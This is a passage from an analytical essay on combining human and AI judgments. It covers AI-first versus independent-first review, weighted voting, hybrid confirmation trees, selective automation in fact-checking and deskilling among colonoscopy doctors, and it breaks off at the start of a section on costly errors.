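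*Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints* (2026) varied when participants could use a language model, but the task was writing essays. When time was short, having the model from the start helped. With more time, those who worked alone first came closest to matching people who had no model, while having the model from the start showed a trend towards worse essays. People who started with the model also developed fewer arguments of their own. An essay has no single right answer, so these results don't carry over directly to diagnosis, but they suggest that the best order may depend on how much time the reviewer has. A court attorney may have four minutes per case, while a radiologist can spend 20 minutes on a difficult scan.

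### Sorting the results

If judging first lowers accuracy only when the AI is much more accurate than the reviewer, AI-first review should do best where the accuracy gap is widest. The table lists the comparisons, including the meal experiment by Buçinca and colleagues, in rough order of that gap. All figures are in percentage points, and a positive number in the last column means AI-first review was more accurate.

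| Task | Accuracy gap | AI-first minus independent-first |
|---|---|---|
| Replacing ingredients in meals | 33 | −1 |
| Heart tracings, before the explanation | 4 to 25 | 14 to 20 |
| Written patient cases | 12 | 3 |
| X-rays of dogs | about 4 | 1 |
| Knee scans, no heat map | −1 to 3 | −3 to 0 |
| Knee scans, heat map | −1 to 3 | 6 to 10 |

The values in the last column don't fall steadily as the gap narrows. AI-first review showed no advantage where the gap was widest, although that result also includes two designs in which people didn't have to judge first. The experiments also differ in too many other ways for the table to show how the gap affects the results. None of them tested this directly by varying the AI's accuracy while keeping the people and cases the same.

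The results are more consistent when sorted by whether the AI was right. When it was right, seeing its answer immediately raised performance by two points on the X-ray findings that radiologists seldom dispute and by about five on the meals. When it was wrong, seeing its answer immediately lowered performance by four points on those X-ray findings and by 19 on the meals. In both experiments, a wrong answer had a larger effect than a right one, but right answers were more common.

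These two differences determine how accurate the AI has to be before AI-first review comes out ahead:

break-even AI accuracy = loss when the AI is wrong / (gain when the AI is right + loss when the AI is wrong)

This gives 67% for the X-rays and about 79% for the meals. If people reacted the same way to a better AI, AI-first review would therefore be more accurate on average with an AI that is right 90% of the time. That is a big assumption, and the inputs are rough. The two differences in the X-ray study are small enough to be chance. The heart tracings also don't fit the pattern well, since AI-first readers had a large advantage with an AI that was right only 70% of the time.

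The best-supported finding is that a visible answer pulls people's judgments towards it, even when the answer is wrong. Agudo and colleagues found this twice, and the red triangles in the X-ray study provide separate evidence from experts. Whether either order leads to better final decisions is much less certain. The advantage of AI-first review on heart tracings is statistically strong but comes from one small experiment with a simulated AI. The 8.9-point advantage in the physicians' trial and the overall result for the knee scans are only suggestive. Of these comparisons, only the physicians' trial used a language model, and that AI had already read the independent-first group's answers when it gave them advice.

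## Letting a fixed rule combine independent verdicts

Instead of choosing whether the reviewer or the AI goes first, a hospital can keep them apart and let a fixed rule combine their verdicts. This prevents the reviewer from clinging to their own verdict or drifting toward the AI's. But a rule that weights the verdicts badly can lose the benefit of an accurate AI, just as a stubborn reviewer can.

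### How much a verdict should count

Suppose an AI is right 90% of the time and a reviewer 70%. Yes and no are equally likely to be the right answer, and each judge is equally accurate on both. Suppose also that their errors are independent among cases with the same right answer, so knowing whether one judge is wrong doesn't help predict whether the other is. In 100 cases, on average, the AI will be right and the reviewer wrong 27 times, and the reverse will happen seven times. When they disagree, the AI is therefore right 79% of the time.

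Odds give the same result more quickly. The AI's odds of being right are 9 to 1 and the reviewer's are 7 to 3, or about 2.33 to 1. Dividing 9 by 2.33 gives 27 to 7. With more judges, the rule multiplies the odds of everyone who answered yes, does the same for everyone who answered no, and picks the side with the larger product. Logarithms turn multiplication into addition, so this is the same as a vote in which each verdict has the weight

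ln(*p* / (1 − *p*))

where *p* is that judge's chance of being right. Ben-Yashar and Nitzan, in *Are Two Better than One?*, credit this formula to two papers. One is *Optimal Decision Rules in Uncertain Dichotomous Choice Situations* (1982), by Nitzan and Paroush, and the other is Shapley and Grofman (1984), *Optimizing group judgmental accuracy in the presence of interdependencies*.

The table shows the weight of an AI's verdict at several levels of accuracy, and how many 70% accurate reviewers would have to disagree with it unanimously before the rule overturned it.

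| AI accuracy | Odds of being right | Weight | Dissenters needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 4 | 1.39 | 2 |
| 90% | 9 | 2.20 | 3 |
| 95% | 19 | 2.94 | 4 |
| 99% | 99 | 4.60 | 6 |

A single reviewer who is less accurate than the AI always gets a smaller weight, so under these assumptions her bare verdict should never overturn the AI's. With numerical estimates, a weaker forecaster whose errors are unrelated to the AI's always deserves some weight, which might move a predicted hospital stay from 10 days to 11. A yes-or-no verdict has no intermediate values, so the reviewer's smaller weight can't change it.

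Several weak judges can still be useful together. Shapley and Grofman give the example of two people who are right 90% of the time and three who are right 60% of the time. A simple majority of all five would be right 87.7% of the time, less often than either strong judge alone. The weighted vote is right 92.7% of the time, because it follows the two strong judges when they agree and the majority of the other three when they don't.

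In another of their examples, three judges are right 55%, 60% and 70% of the time, and the best judge should decide alone. If the 55% judge improves to 65%, a simple majority becomes the best rule, because the two weaker judges' odds of being right then multiply to 2.79, more than the best judge's 2.33.

Even a large panel of reviewers adds little to a strong AI's accuracy. If a hospital asked three 70% accurate reviewers about every case and overturned a 90% accurate AI only when all three disagreed with it, accuracy would rise to 91%. With six such reviewers and a 99% accurate AI, the same rule would add about five correct answers in 10,000 cases.

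Even these gains depend on reviewers making separate mistakes. Suppose all of them get the same 15% of cases wrong because they learned from the same textbook, and the AI's errors are unrelated to theirs. Then a unanimous panel, however large, should not overturn an AI that is right 90% of the time. Shapley and Grofman suggest treating people who tend to err together as a bloc. The combiner finds the best rule for reaching a verdict within each bloc, then gives that verdict a single weight based on its accuracy.

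### When one reviewer can overturn the AI

The result about a lone reviewer also assumes that a judge's yes is as reliable as their no, which often isn't true. The cautious emergency doctors that Alur and colleagues studied sent home about 23% of the patients who did well and only about 1% of those who had a bad outcome. A decision to send someone home therefore multiplied the odds that the patient would be fine by about 23, as much as a verdict from a judge who is right 96% of the time. If the only aim is average accuracy and the errors are unrelated, that decision should outweigh an "admit" from an AI that is 90% accurate on both kinds of patient. A decision to admit multiplied the odds of a bad outcome by only 1.3. A hospital with enough records should therefore give a doctor's "send home" and "admit" separate weights.

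The rule must also account for base rates. If one patient in five has a disease, the odds are 4 to 1 against it before either verdict. Suppose an AI that is 90% accurate on both sick and healthy patients answers yes, and a reviewer who is 75% accurate on both answers no. The AI's yes multiplies the odds of disease by 9 and the reviewer's no divides them by 3, which leaves them at 9 to 12, so the right decision is no. One fairly good dissenter can overturn the AI's yes here because that yes is correct only 69% of the time in this population. Shapley and Grofman account for base rates by requiring a larger weighted majority for the less likely answer, while leaving each judge's weight unchanged.

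### The hybrid confirmation tree

Even when a reviewer's dissent can't overturn the AI's answer, it is evidence that the answer is less likely to be right. In the first example, the AI is right 95% of the time when the reviewer agrees with it and 79% of the time when she doesn't, so a disagreement is a good reason to ask someone else. In the hybrid confirmation tree described earlier, a second person therefore breaks ties between the first person and the AI, also without seeing the AI's answer.

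The result is always the majority of three verdicts, although the second person's is often unnecessary. It differs from the AI's answer only when both people disagree with the AI. Let *p* be each person's chance of being right and *a* the AI's. With independent errors, both people correct a wrong AI with probability (1 − *a*)*p*² and overturn a right one with probability *a*(1 − *p*)². This gives

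tree's accuracy = *a* + (1 − *a*)*p*² − *a*(1 − *p*)²

The tree is more accurate than the AI alone when the second term is larger than the third, or

(*p* / (1 − *p*))² > *a* / (1 − *a*)

In words, the square of a person's odds of being right must exceed the AI's odds. If the two people differ in accuracy, the product of their odds must exceed the AI's. Ben-Yashar and Nitzan prove more generally that adding two members to a group improves its majority vote if their combined weight exceeds that of the best existing member. Here, the AI is the only existing member.

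| People's accuracy | AI must be below | Tree's accuracy with a 90% AI | Cases needing a tiebreaker |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 84.5% | 86.8% | 34% |
| 75% | 90.0% | 90.0% | 30% |
| 80% | 94.1% | 92.8% | 26% |
| 90% | 98.8% | 97.2% | 18% |

The second row shows the pair from the earlier examples, in which the reviewer's usual habits of revising or keeping a verdict lowered accuracy to 81%. The tree prevents all of that loss by reaching 90%, but the hospital would have had the same accuracy with no people involved.

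It is much easier for the tree to beat a person working alone. Rearranging the formula gives

tree's accuracy = *p* + *p*(1 − *p*)(2*a* − 1)

so the tree does better than one person whenever the AI does better than a coin toss. A report that the tree "improves on human judgment" is therefore weak evidence that people should be involved.

Because the outcome is a majority of three, the order in which the two people review a case doesn't affect accuracy, but it does affect how much of each person's time is needed. Suppose a hospital uses a junior doctor who is right 70% of the time, a senior doctor who is right 90% of the time, and an AI that is also right 90% of the time. The tree is right 93.6% of the time in either order. If the junior doctor goes first, the senior doctor has to look at only 34% of the cases.

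### When the judges share mistakes

In *The hybrid confirmation tree*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) extend the formula to judges whose answers are correlated. They measure the correlation with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two judges agree only as often as expected from their accuracies and 1 when they always agree. In their model, the tiebreaker and the AI each copy the first person's answer in some share of cases and otherwise judge independently.

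Correlation between the two people makes the tiebreaker less useful, because a second person who shares the first one's mistake will confirm it. If the people are right 80% of the time and their kappa is 0.3, the tree is more accurate than the AI only when the AI's accuracy is below 88.7%, compared with 94.1% if the people's errors were independent. If the two people always agree, the tree gives the first person's answer.

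Correlation between people and the AI does a different kind of harm, because people then tend to miss the AI's mistakes. Fairly mild correlations are enough to make the tree less accurate than the AI alone. With a 90% accurate AI, a kappa of 0.3 between the two people and 0.2 between the first person and the AI lowers the tree's accuracy from 92.8% to 87.9%.

The paper tests the tree on six data sets: two on skin cancer, two on geopolitical forecasts, one on deepfake videos and one on whether defendants would be rearrested. In all six, the tree was more accurate than a majority vote of three people, by 2.3 to 10.4 percentage points, and it needed 28% to 44% fewer human judgments. It was also more accurate than majority votes of 15 people. But it was less accurate than the machine alone in every data set, including the one on rearrest, where the machine was only slightly better than the people.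 The researchers set the machine's threshold for answering yes at the level that suited the tree best, so the comparison, if anything, favoured the tree.

The measured correlations explain this result. In five of the six data sets, people's answers were more strongly correlated with one another's than with the machine's, but both kinds of kappa were above zero. With these values, the researchers' model correctly predicted that in all six data sets the tree would beat the majority vote and lose to the machine.

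Changing the machine's threshold didn't reverse the result. If the machine labels every skin lesion as cancer, for example, the tree gives the same answer unless both dermatologists disagree with it, so the tree misses few cancers but raises many false alarms. A threshold at the other extreme has the opposite effect. As the threshold changed, the tree traded missed cancers against false alarms in the same pattern as the machine, but performed worse.

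As rules of thumb, Berger and colleagues suggest considering the tree in place of a single person if the reduction in errors justifies the cost of tiebreakers, and in place of a small human panel if the AI is at least as good as the average person. Both rules are sensible, but neither compares the tree with the AI alone. The paper's reasons for keeping people involved are mainly accountability, public trust and the law. The tree does guarantee that at least one person has independently reached every final answer.

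### Comparing the tree with AI advice

*Beyond AI advice*, by much the same team, compared the tree with showing people the AI's answer and letting them decide. Berger and colleagues reanalysed ten data sets containing more than 41,000 judgments by 1,229 people. They simulated the tree by pairing people who had judged the same case without the AI's help and working out what the rule would have decided. They then compared those decisions with the answers of people who had received the AI's advice.

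The tree was 4.45 percentage points more accurate overall (95% interval 3.73 to 5.27). The advantage ranged from 0.3 points for judging whether beer reviews were positive or negative to 6.65 points for judging whether hotel reviews were fake.

Nearly all of the difference comes from how each method settled disagreements, which arose in about a third of cases. When the AI was right, people who had received its advice adopted its answer in only 34% of disagreements, while tiebreakers sided with it in 71%. When the AI was wrong, advised people rejected its answer in 80% of disagreements and tiebreakers in 47%. Tiebreakers did worse here because cases an AI gets wrong are often hard for people too, and finding the right answer independently is harder than keeping one you already have.

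The AI was right in more of these disagreements than it was wrong, in about 21% of all cases compared with 13%. The approximate number of correct answers per 100 cases, counting only the disagreements, is therefore:

| Method | AI right (21 cases) | AI wrong (13 cases) | Total correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person decides after AI advice | 7 | 10 | 17 to 18 |
| Tiebreaker decides | 15 | 6 | 21 |
| AI decides | 21 | 0 | 21 |

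By this rough calculation, the tree recovered the accuracy that people lost by rejecting good advice, but on average it did no better than the AI alone. The paper's supplement compares the tree and people with advice against the AI in each data set. The tree narrowed the gap where people with advice had done worse than the AI, and increased the lead where they had done better.

The average hides large differences between tasks. For book reviews, people were right 88% of the time and the AI 84%. The formula predicts that the tree would be right about 95% of the time if all their errors were independent. The real figure is probably lower, since people tend to misread the same reviews. An independent second opinion is most valuable on this kind of task, and here the AI was slightly less accurate than people.

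The tree's advantage also seems to depend on when people saw the AI's advice. In the four data sets where people judged first and then revised (two on skin cancer, one on deepfakes and one on rearrest), the tree beat them by 3.3 to 5.8 points. In the other six, people saw the AI's answer while they were judging, and the tree's advantage was at most three points, except on the fake hotel reviews. This pattern would fit with people clinging to a view once they have stated it, but it is weak evidence because the tasks and the people also differed.

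There are other reasons for caution. In four of the ten data sets, different people judged with and without advice, so the researchers had to infer how often advice changed someone's mind by comparing the two groups. The tiebreakers were also people answering an ordinary question, so they didn't know that anyone had disagreed. A real tiebreaker would know that the case was disputed, and might take more care or try to guess which answer was the AI's.

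### Fake hotel reviews

Of the ten data sets, the one on fake reviews has by far the widest known accuracy gap, so it is the best test of what the tree does when the AI is much more accurate than the person. In the original experiment, by Lai and Tan, people read reviews of Chicago hotels and judged whether each was genuine or written by someone paid to invent it. Without help, they were right 51% of the time, barely better than guessing. The AI, a simple model based on which words appeared in a review, was right 87% of the time.

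The formula gives the tree an accuracy of about 70%, which is 17 points lower than the AI alone. The first person disagrees with the AI on nearly half of the reviews, and the tiebreaker's accuracy on those is close to chance. Of every 100 reviews, the two people together correct about three of the AI's mistakes and overturn about 21 of its right answers.

The tree also had its largest advantage over ordinary advice here. If the tree was right about 70% of the time, its 6.65-point lead means that people who had seen the AI's answer were right only about 63% of the time. Even a near-random tiebreaker was an improvement on that. A large gain over AI advice can therefore occur in a task where people should not overrule the AI at all.

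In the same experiment, Berger and colleagues also compared the tree with 16 versions of AI advice that came with explanations or other information, using four of the ten data sets. The tree was more accurate in 11 comparisons, about equal in two, and less accurate in three, all on fake hotel reviews. The most successful version gave people only the AI's answer and its accuracy rate. It beat the tree by six points, which would put people at about 76%, 11 points below the AI.

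According to the paper's analysis, people in this task could have matched or beaten the tree by accepting more of the AI's advice, without getting better at telling good advice from bad. A log-odds vote would go further and ignore the people completely, because more than 40 of them would have to unanimously disagree with the AI to outweigh its verdict, even if their mistakes were independent.

Requiring a person's approval adds little protection here either. When someone who is right 51% of the time independently agrees with the AI, the chance that the answer is correct rises from 87% to about 87.5%.

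### What tiebreakers cost

The tree needed a tiebreaker in 20% of cases for expert endoscopists and in 49% for fake hotel reviews. On average across the ten data sets, it used about 34 more human judgments per 100 cases than giving one person advice. Accuracy was 4.45 percentage points higher, so each additional correct decision took between seven and eight extra judgments. That could be worthwhile in cancer screening but not in sorting beer reviews.

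Tiebreakers are needed most often when people are least able to help, because people who are close to guessing often disagree with a good AI. They also settle those disagreements badly. On the hotel reviews, the tree used 149 human judgments per 100 cases and still did worse than the AI alone.

The choice of people also matters. In the data sets where the same people judged with and without the AI, Berger and colleagues sorted them into low, middle and high performers. Putting a low performer in a tree with a high performer was 17 points more accurate than giving the low performer the AI's advice. But pairing anyone with a low performer was one to three points less accurate than AI advice. The researchers suggest saving scarce experts for the tiebreaks, where they would see only the disputed cases.

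### Rules that use confidence

The tree gives a hesitant verdict the same weight as a certain one. A rule can do better by giving more weight to whoever is surer, as the pairs do in the model by Bahrami and colleagues.

Suppose a reviewer is 95% sure of her verdict on half of the cases and 55% sure on the other half, and she is right as often as she says, so she is right 75% of the time overall. Suppose also that an AI is right 90% of the time on both kinds of case, and its errors are unrelated to hers. If the rule uses only her verdict, it should always follow the AI. If it also uses her confidence, it should follow her on the cases where she is 95% sure, because her odds of being right are 19 to 1 and the AI's are 9 to 1, and follow the AI on the rest. This raises accuracy from 90% to 92.5% without adding a second person.

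If the AI's confidence varies too, the gain can be larger. Suppose it is 99% confident on half of the cases and 81% confident on the other half. Suppose also that its confidence, like hers, matches its accuracy, and that which cases are easy for it is unrelated to which are easy for her. Following the more confident verdict in each case then gives 93.5% accuracy. A reviewer who knows something the AI doesn't, such as the daughter's phone call, can also make the rule follow her verdict by marking it as certain.

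Overconfidence can more than undo these gains. If the same reviewer says she is 95% sure on half of the cases but is right on only 80% of those, a rule that takes her stated confidence at face value will be right on 85% of all cases, five points below the AI alone. The remedy is to replace her stated confidence with her accuracy on past cases where she reported the same confidence. When she reports 95%, the rule then uses 80% and selects the AI's verdict.

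Researchers have built more elaborate versions of this idea. *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity* (Steyvers and colleagues, 2022) presents a Bayesian model for combining human and AI judgments. In 2025, Zöller and colleagues used a weighted combination of human and AI diagnoses on written patient cases, and reported that mixed groups of people and AIs were the most accurate. Berger and colleagues cite both studies as evidence that people's decisions tend to resemble other people's more than a machine's. A person who is accurate enough can therefore add more to an AI than to another person who is as accurate as the AI.

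Berger and colleagues object that such methods need complex weights and a lot of past data, whereas the tree needs neither. That is an advantage for a clinic that has just bought its first AI. But without past data, the clinic can't check whether its doctors' squared odds exceed the AI's odds, so it can't know whether the tree is better than the AI alone. Once it has that data, it can also use it to weight the verdicts.

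But good records don't guarantee that a rule will improve accuracy. Kong and colleagues simulated a confidence-based rule with such records, and it was slightly less accurate than GPT-4o alone.

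## What changes as the AI pulls ahead

The rules in the last section require a person to judge every case. Under selective automation, the AI decides the cases it is confident about and people decide the rest. The order of review then matters only for the cases that reach a person. For those cases, a hospital or newsroom still has to choose whether to show the reviewer the AI's judgment.

*Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) tested both versions on members of the public checking facts. Its August 2026 version also estimates what would happen with a much stronger AI.

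### Accuracy at each level of AI confidence

Participants read statements from Wikipedia and judged whether each was true. They could search the web and earned 35 cents for each correct answer, plus a chance at $20. About 65% of the statements were true. The AI, GPT-4o without internet access, gave each statement a probability of being true. The researchers adjusted these probabilities against the known answers so that, for example, about 80% of the statements rated at 80% were true.

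When such an AI rates a statement at 80%, it should answer "true", and it will be right 80% of the time. At 30%, it should answer "false", and it will be right 70% of the time. If *x* is the AI's probability that a statement is true, its accuracy is the larger of *x* and 1 − *x*.

The key quantity in the paper is *V*(*x*), a person's accuracy when they know that the AI's probability is *x*. The AI should decide a case when

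*V*(*x*) < max(*x*, 1 − *x*)

and a person should decide it otherwise. *V* already reflects how hard people work and how they weigh the AI's view against their own, so a designer can apply the rule without knowing why people behave as they do. To estimate it, the researchers had 1,501 people judge 30 statements each in July 2024, with the AI's probability on the screen. The table gives four points on the curve.

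| AI's probability that the statement is true | Accuracy of the AI alone | Accuracy of people shown the probability |
|---|---|---|
| 24% | 76% | 73% |
| 50% | 50% | 62% |
| 57% | 57% | 64% |
| 81% | 81% | 79% |

People were more accurate than the AI when it gave a probability between 33% and 69%, and less accurate outside that range. Across all the statements, people were right 73.5% of the time and the AI 73.3%, so the averages alone don't show that it mattered who decided.

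Part of the trouble outside the range was that people made less effort. They spent about 40% less time on a statement that the AI rated as certainly true than on one it rated at 50%. They were also too sure of themselves. Of the statements they rated as definitely false, 29% were true. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that correcting people's overconfidence in their own judgment would raise accuracy by 1.7 percentage points, while correcting their distrust of the AI would raise it by only 0.1. Telling these people how good the AI was would therefore have helped very little. Agarwal's earlier research with other collaborators found distrust of the AI but no overconfidence among professional radiologists.

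### What blinding cost

In September 2024, the researchers tried five arrangements on another 2,000 people, who each judged eight statements under each arrangement. The table also includes the accuracy of the AI alone, which the researchers calculated from its probabilities.

| Arrangement | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| People decide, without seeing the AI's probability | 68.9% |
| People decide, and see the AI's probability | 72.3% |
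| People decide, and see only a low, middle or high probability | 72.5% |
| AI decides everything | 73.3% |
| AI decides when confident; people judge the rest blind | 74.7% |
| AI decides when confident; people judge the rest and see its probability | 74.9% |

Blinding people on every statement lowered performance by about 3.5 points, compared with 0.2 points when they were blinded only on the statements where the AI was unsure. The 0.2-point drop could easily be due to chance (p = 0.44).

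This is because a probability near 50% gives a person very little information. On statements the AI thought were probably false, people were right 61% of the time without its view and 73% with it. On statements it thought were probably true, they were right 74% of the time without its view and 78% with it. On the uncertain statements in between, people were right 64% of the time without it, and *V* predicts the same accuracy for people who could see the AI's probability. The accuracy lost to blinding was on the cases where the AI was confident, which people don't decide under selective automation.

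The blind version of selective automation also took less work. It left slightly more statements to the AI, and people averaged about 16 seconds per statement, compared with about 20 when they could see the AI's probability. These averages count statements left to the AI as zero seconds.

Blinded participants never saw the AI's answer, and nobody judged first and then revised, so the experiment doesn't test independent-first review directly. It does suggest that reviewers' own judgments could have added little more accuracy. The researchers fitted a statistical model to combine people's stated probabilities with the AI's as well as possible, and it was right 75.3% of the time, about the same as the best arrangement. People gave those probabilities with the AI's on the screen, which lowered their effort by around 10%, so fully independent judgments might have added slightly more.

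Unaided people were less accurate than the AI on average, and their 68.9% accuracy was not much better than answering "true" to everything. But they did add information, since the best arrangement beat the AI alone by 1.6 points (p < 0.001). Like Reviewer B, who knew about the daughter's phone call, they were useful in a minority of cases, and the AI's uncertainty was enough to identify those cases.

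Selective automation depends on knowing when the AI's confidence is justified. Agarwal and colleagues could check this against about 42,000 statements with known answers. A clinic with 200 past cases would have a much rougher estimate of the right confidence threshold, and might have to revise it whenever its patients or software changed.

### Replacing GPT-4o with a stronger model

If people respond to a new AI's probabilities as they did to the old one's, a designer can predict how often they will be right with the new AI without recruiting new participants. Agarwal and colleagues did this for GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model in mid-2026. They had it rate 5,000 of the statements, then used the *V* they had measured in 2024 to estimate how often lay fact-checkers would be right.

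| AI | AI decides everything | People decide everything, seeing the AI's probability | Best mix | Share that people decide in the best mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 73.3% | 74.1% | 75.7% | 45.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, no web search | 80.4% | 78.3% | 81.1% | 14.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, web search | 86.4% | 83.0% | 86.7% | 13.9% |

With Sol and web search, people would still judge 139 of every 1,000 statements, but they would get only about four more right than Sol would have. That is one extra correct answer for every 35 judgments, compared with about one for every 20 with GPT-4o. Before rounding, the best mix beats full automation by 0.4 points, whereas it was 2.3 points with GPT-4o. Most of the 139 statements are near the edge of the range where people do better, so it hardly matters who decides them.

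The estimates also show that the same habits can do more harm as the AI becomes more accurate. Letting people make every decision while seeing the AI's probability is 0.8 points better than using GPT-4o alone but 3.4 points worse than using Sol alone. Similarly, a hybrid confirmation tree with two people who are each right 69% of the time and make independent errors would improve on GPT-4o but not on Sol with web search.

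Blinding people on every statement would lower accuracy much more with Sol than with GPT-4o. Their solo accuracy doesn't depend on the AI, so it would stay at about 69%, about 14 points below what they would achieve if they could see Sol's probabilities. In the experiment with GPT-4o, the loss was about 3.5 points. But if Sol decided the cases on which it was confident, blinding people on the rest would lower accuracy by at most 0.4 points, because a designer could always let Sol decide everything, which is only 0.4 points less accurate than the best mix.

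The method predicted the accuracy of all five arrangements in the September experiment to within 1.6 points, but that experiment tested new ways of using the same AI, and replacing the AI is a bigger change. GPT-4o couldn't search the web, while people used outside sources for more than 60% of statements, so they could easily find something it didn't know. Sol with web search may already have read the same pages, so if it is still unsure, someone who repeats the search may find nothing new. The estimate for Sol without web search avoids much of this problem, and the gain from involving people there is still only about 0.7 points.

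Sol may also have made fewer mistakes than were counted. The researchers checked 20 statements where Sol disagreed with the official answer and found that answer wrong or ambiguous for 12 of them. If those 20 are typical, Sol's real error rate is closer to 5% than to 14%. People would then have even less to correct, although professional fact-checkers might still find more mistakes than these participants did.

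### Evidence from many experiments

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that each measured the performance of people alone, an AI alone and the two together. To compare different tasks, it used Hedges' *g*, which expresses a difference in standard deviations. On average, people with an AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64) but worse than the people or the AI alone, whichever was better (*g* = −0.23, 95% interval −0.39 to −0.07).

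The average combines two opposite results. When people were better than the AI, the combination outperformed both (*g* = 0.46), but when the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone (*g* = −0.54). In more than 95% of the combinations, a person made the final decision after receiving the AI's input.

One of the pooled studies tested different tasks using the same screen and participant pool, with an AI that was 73% accurate on each task. People judging whether hotel reviews were fake were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI, four points below the AI's own accuracy. People classifying pictures of birds were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI, well above what either achieved alone.

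Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. That may be true, but a fixed habit could produce a similar split. Suppose two judges, a person and an AI, make numerical estimates with unrelated errors, one has twice the error variance of the other, and the person always gives their own view a weight of 0.7. If the person is the better judge, the final error variance is 0.67 times the person's own. If the AI is the better judge, it is 1.07 times the AI's. Reviewers who keep working the same way can therefore go from improving on the better judge to doing worse than it, just because the AI has overtaken them.

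Most of those experiments used older kinds of AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI, with almost entirely different studies. People with an AI again did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53) but worse than whichever did better alone, the person or the AI (*g* = −0.35, 95% interval −0.52 to −0.18). Without eight outlying experiments, the second figure shrinks to −0.20. Its interval overlaps a lot with the 2024 one, so the results don't show that the losses have grown since then.

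The new figure also needs more caution than the old one, partly because AI agents found the studies and extracted the numbers. The researchers checked 30 papers at each stage, which they describe as a sanity check. A second AI, from a different company, found no wrong numbers in the 30 papers it checked, but different models can make the same mistakes. Only 54 experiments tested the AI alone, so most of the 420 papers couldn't be used in the comparison with the better of the human and the AI.

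In the new analysis, combinations of people and AI did better when each handled different parts of a task (p = 0.031). This fits only loosely with the success of selective automation in the fact-checking experiment, because dividing a task into parts isn't the same as dividing up the cases. The researchers also tested many such factors without correcting for the number of tests.

### How wide the gaps are

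For the fact-checkers, the accuracy gap would be about 17 points with Sol, compared with about 4 with GPT-4o. In the diagnosis trials described earlier, it was 12 points with a version of GPT-4 and about 40 with GPT-5. The gaps for the two tasks aren't directly comparable, because a true-or-false answer is easier to guess correctly than a kidney disease diagnosis.

AI has pulled further ahead in chess. UX Tigers, a blog about user-experience design, gives ratings of about 3,550 for the best programs and about 2,850 for the best people. By the usual formula, a player rated 700 lower would score about 2% of the available points. But people and programs seldom play each other, so their ratings may not be comparable. According to the blog, teams of a person and a computer were the best players for around a decade, until human help no longer improved the programs' play.

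People have more to offer where they notice things that the AI doesn't. For example, radiologists' chest X-ray reports added information to all five image models that Guo and colleagues tested. The gap between people and AI is also narrower on creative tasks. In AutoAnalysis, people did about as well as AI alone on these tasks, but clearly worse on tasks that involved choosing between options.

### When people lose practice

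The accuracy gap can also widen because people get worse. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four centres in Poland that introduced AI for spotting polyps in late 2021. From then on, the date determined whether the AI was on, so the same doctors worked both with and without it. The researchers compared unaided colonoscopies from the three months before the AI was introduced with unaided ones from the three months after. All 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies each.

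The main measure was the share of colonoscopies in which a doctor found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer. In colonoscopies done without AI, this share fell from 28.4% (226 of 795) before the system arrived to 22.4% (145 of 648) afterwards, a drop of six percentage points (95% interval 1.6 to 10.5). The drop remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex.

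Doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of colonoscopies on days when the AI was on. That was about three points higher than on days when it was off, but about three points lower than the same doctors' rate before the AI arrived, although the fall from the earlier rate was not significant. If the fall is real, a hospital that measures its doctors' solo accuracy only after they have got used to an AI will overestimate both how much more accurate the AI is than they are and how much it helps.

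The decline may not have involved the most dangerous growths. The average number of advanced adenomas per colonoscopy hardly changed (0.062 before and 0.063 after), and doctors found six cancers before and eight after. These numbers are too small to be sure.

There are good reasons to doubt that the AI caused the decline. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI at Queen Mary University of London, noted that the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382, counting those done with AI, so doctors may have been tired or rushed. Budzyń and colleagues explain that Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, which let the centres take more people from their waiting lists. That could have changed the mix of patients as well as the workload. The researchers had no data on how long doctors spent looking as they withdrew the scope, which would have shown whether they were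 hurrying, and no comparison group of centres without AI. Detection fell most at the two centres where it had been highest, and the researchers acknowledge that unusually high rates tend to fall anyway.

Allan Tucker, a professor of AI at Brunel University of London, called the study solid but noted that it covered only one AI system and that the endoscopy department had been through other major changes. In Ynetnews' *AI use in colonoscopies may erode doctors’ tumor detection skills, study finds*, Osmani also questioned whether doctors with more than 27 years of experience could lose a skill in three months. He thought it more likely that they behaved differently when the AI was unavailable. If so, the doctors could still find polyps as well as before but had got used to waiting for a prompt, a habit that should be easier to reverse than a lost skill.

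Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter with the same title as the study, argue that practising a task less is not necessarily harmful to doctors once a reliable tool has taken it over. The danger comes when the tool fails or misleads doctors who can no longer manage without it. They recommend regular periods of work or simulation with the AI off, and separate records of how well doctors perform with and without it. In their reply to the letters, Budzyń and two co-authors describe the study as hypothesis-generating and suggest that cognitive forcing might help restore critical thinking.

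Judging first is one way to do that, because reviewers who do it on every case keep practising. They also find out straight away when a good AI disagrees with them, which gives them a chance to learn.

The colonoscopy study gives two reasons to be careful with this argument. After AI arrived, the Polish doctors still examined nearly half of their patients without it, yet their unaided detection fell. If the AI was responsible, regular unaided work wasn't enough to prevent the decline. Budzyń and colleagues also cite a mammography experiment in which readers detected less when they expected AI support. A reviewer in independent-first review always expects AI support, so their first judgment may be less careful than that of someone without it.

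Practice also doesn't have to affect the outcome. A fact-checking service that used Sol could have people judge a random 5% of statements without seeing its answer, record how they did and publish Sol's verdict anyway. This would take staff time but wouldn't reduce accuracy, whereas publishing the people's verdicts on those statements would lower overall accuracy by about 0.9 points. Keeping practice separate from the outcome is harder in colonoscopy, where a polyp that a doctor misses while practising without the AI stays in the patient unless someone looks again.

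## When review is meant to catch serious errors

The experiments described so far mostly count every mistake equally. A newspaper may care far more about the one false claim that gets it sued. This is the basis of the most serious objection to the argument against judging first:

1. Some errors cost much more than others, so a less accurate arrangement can still do less harm.
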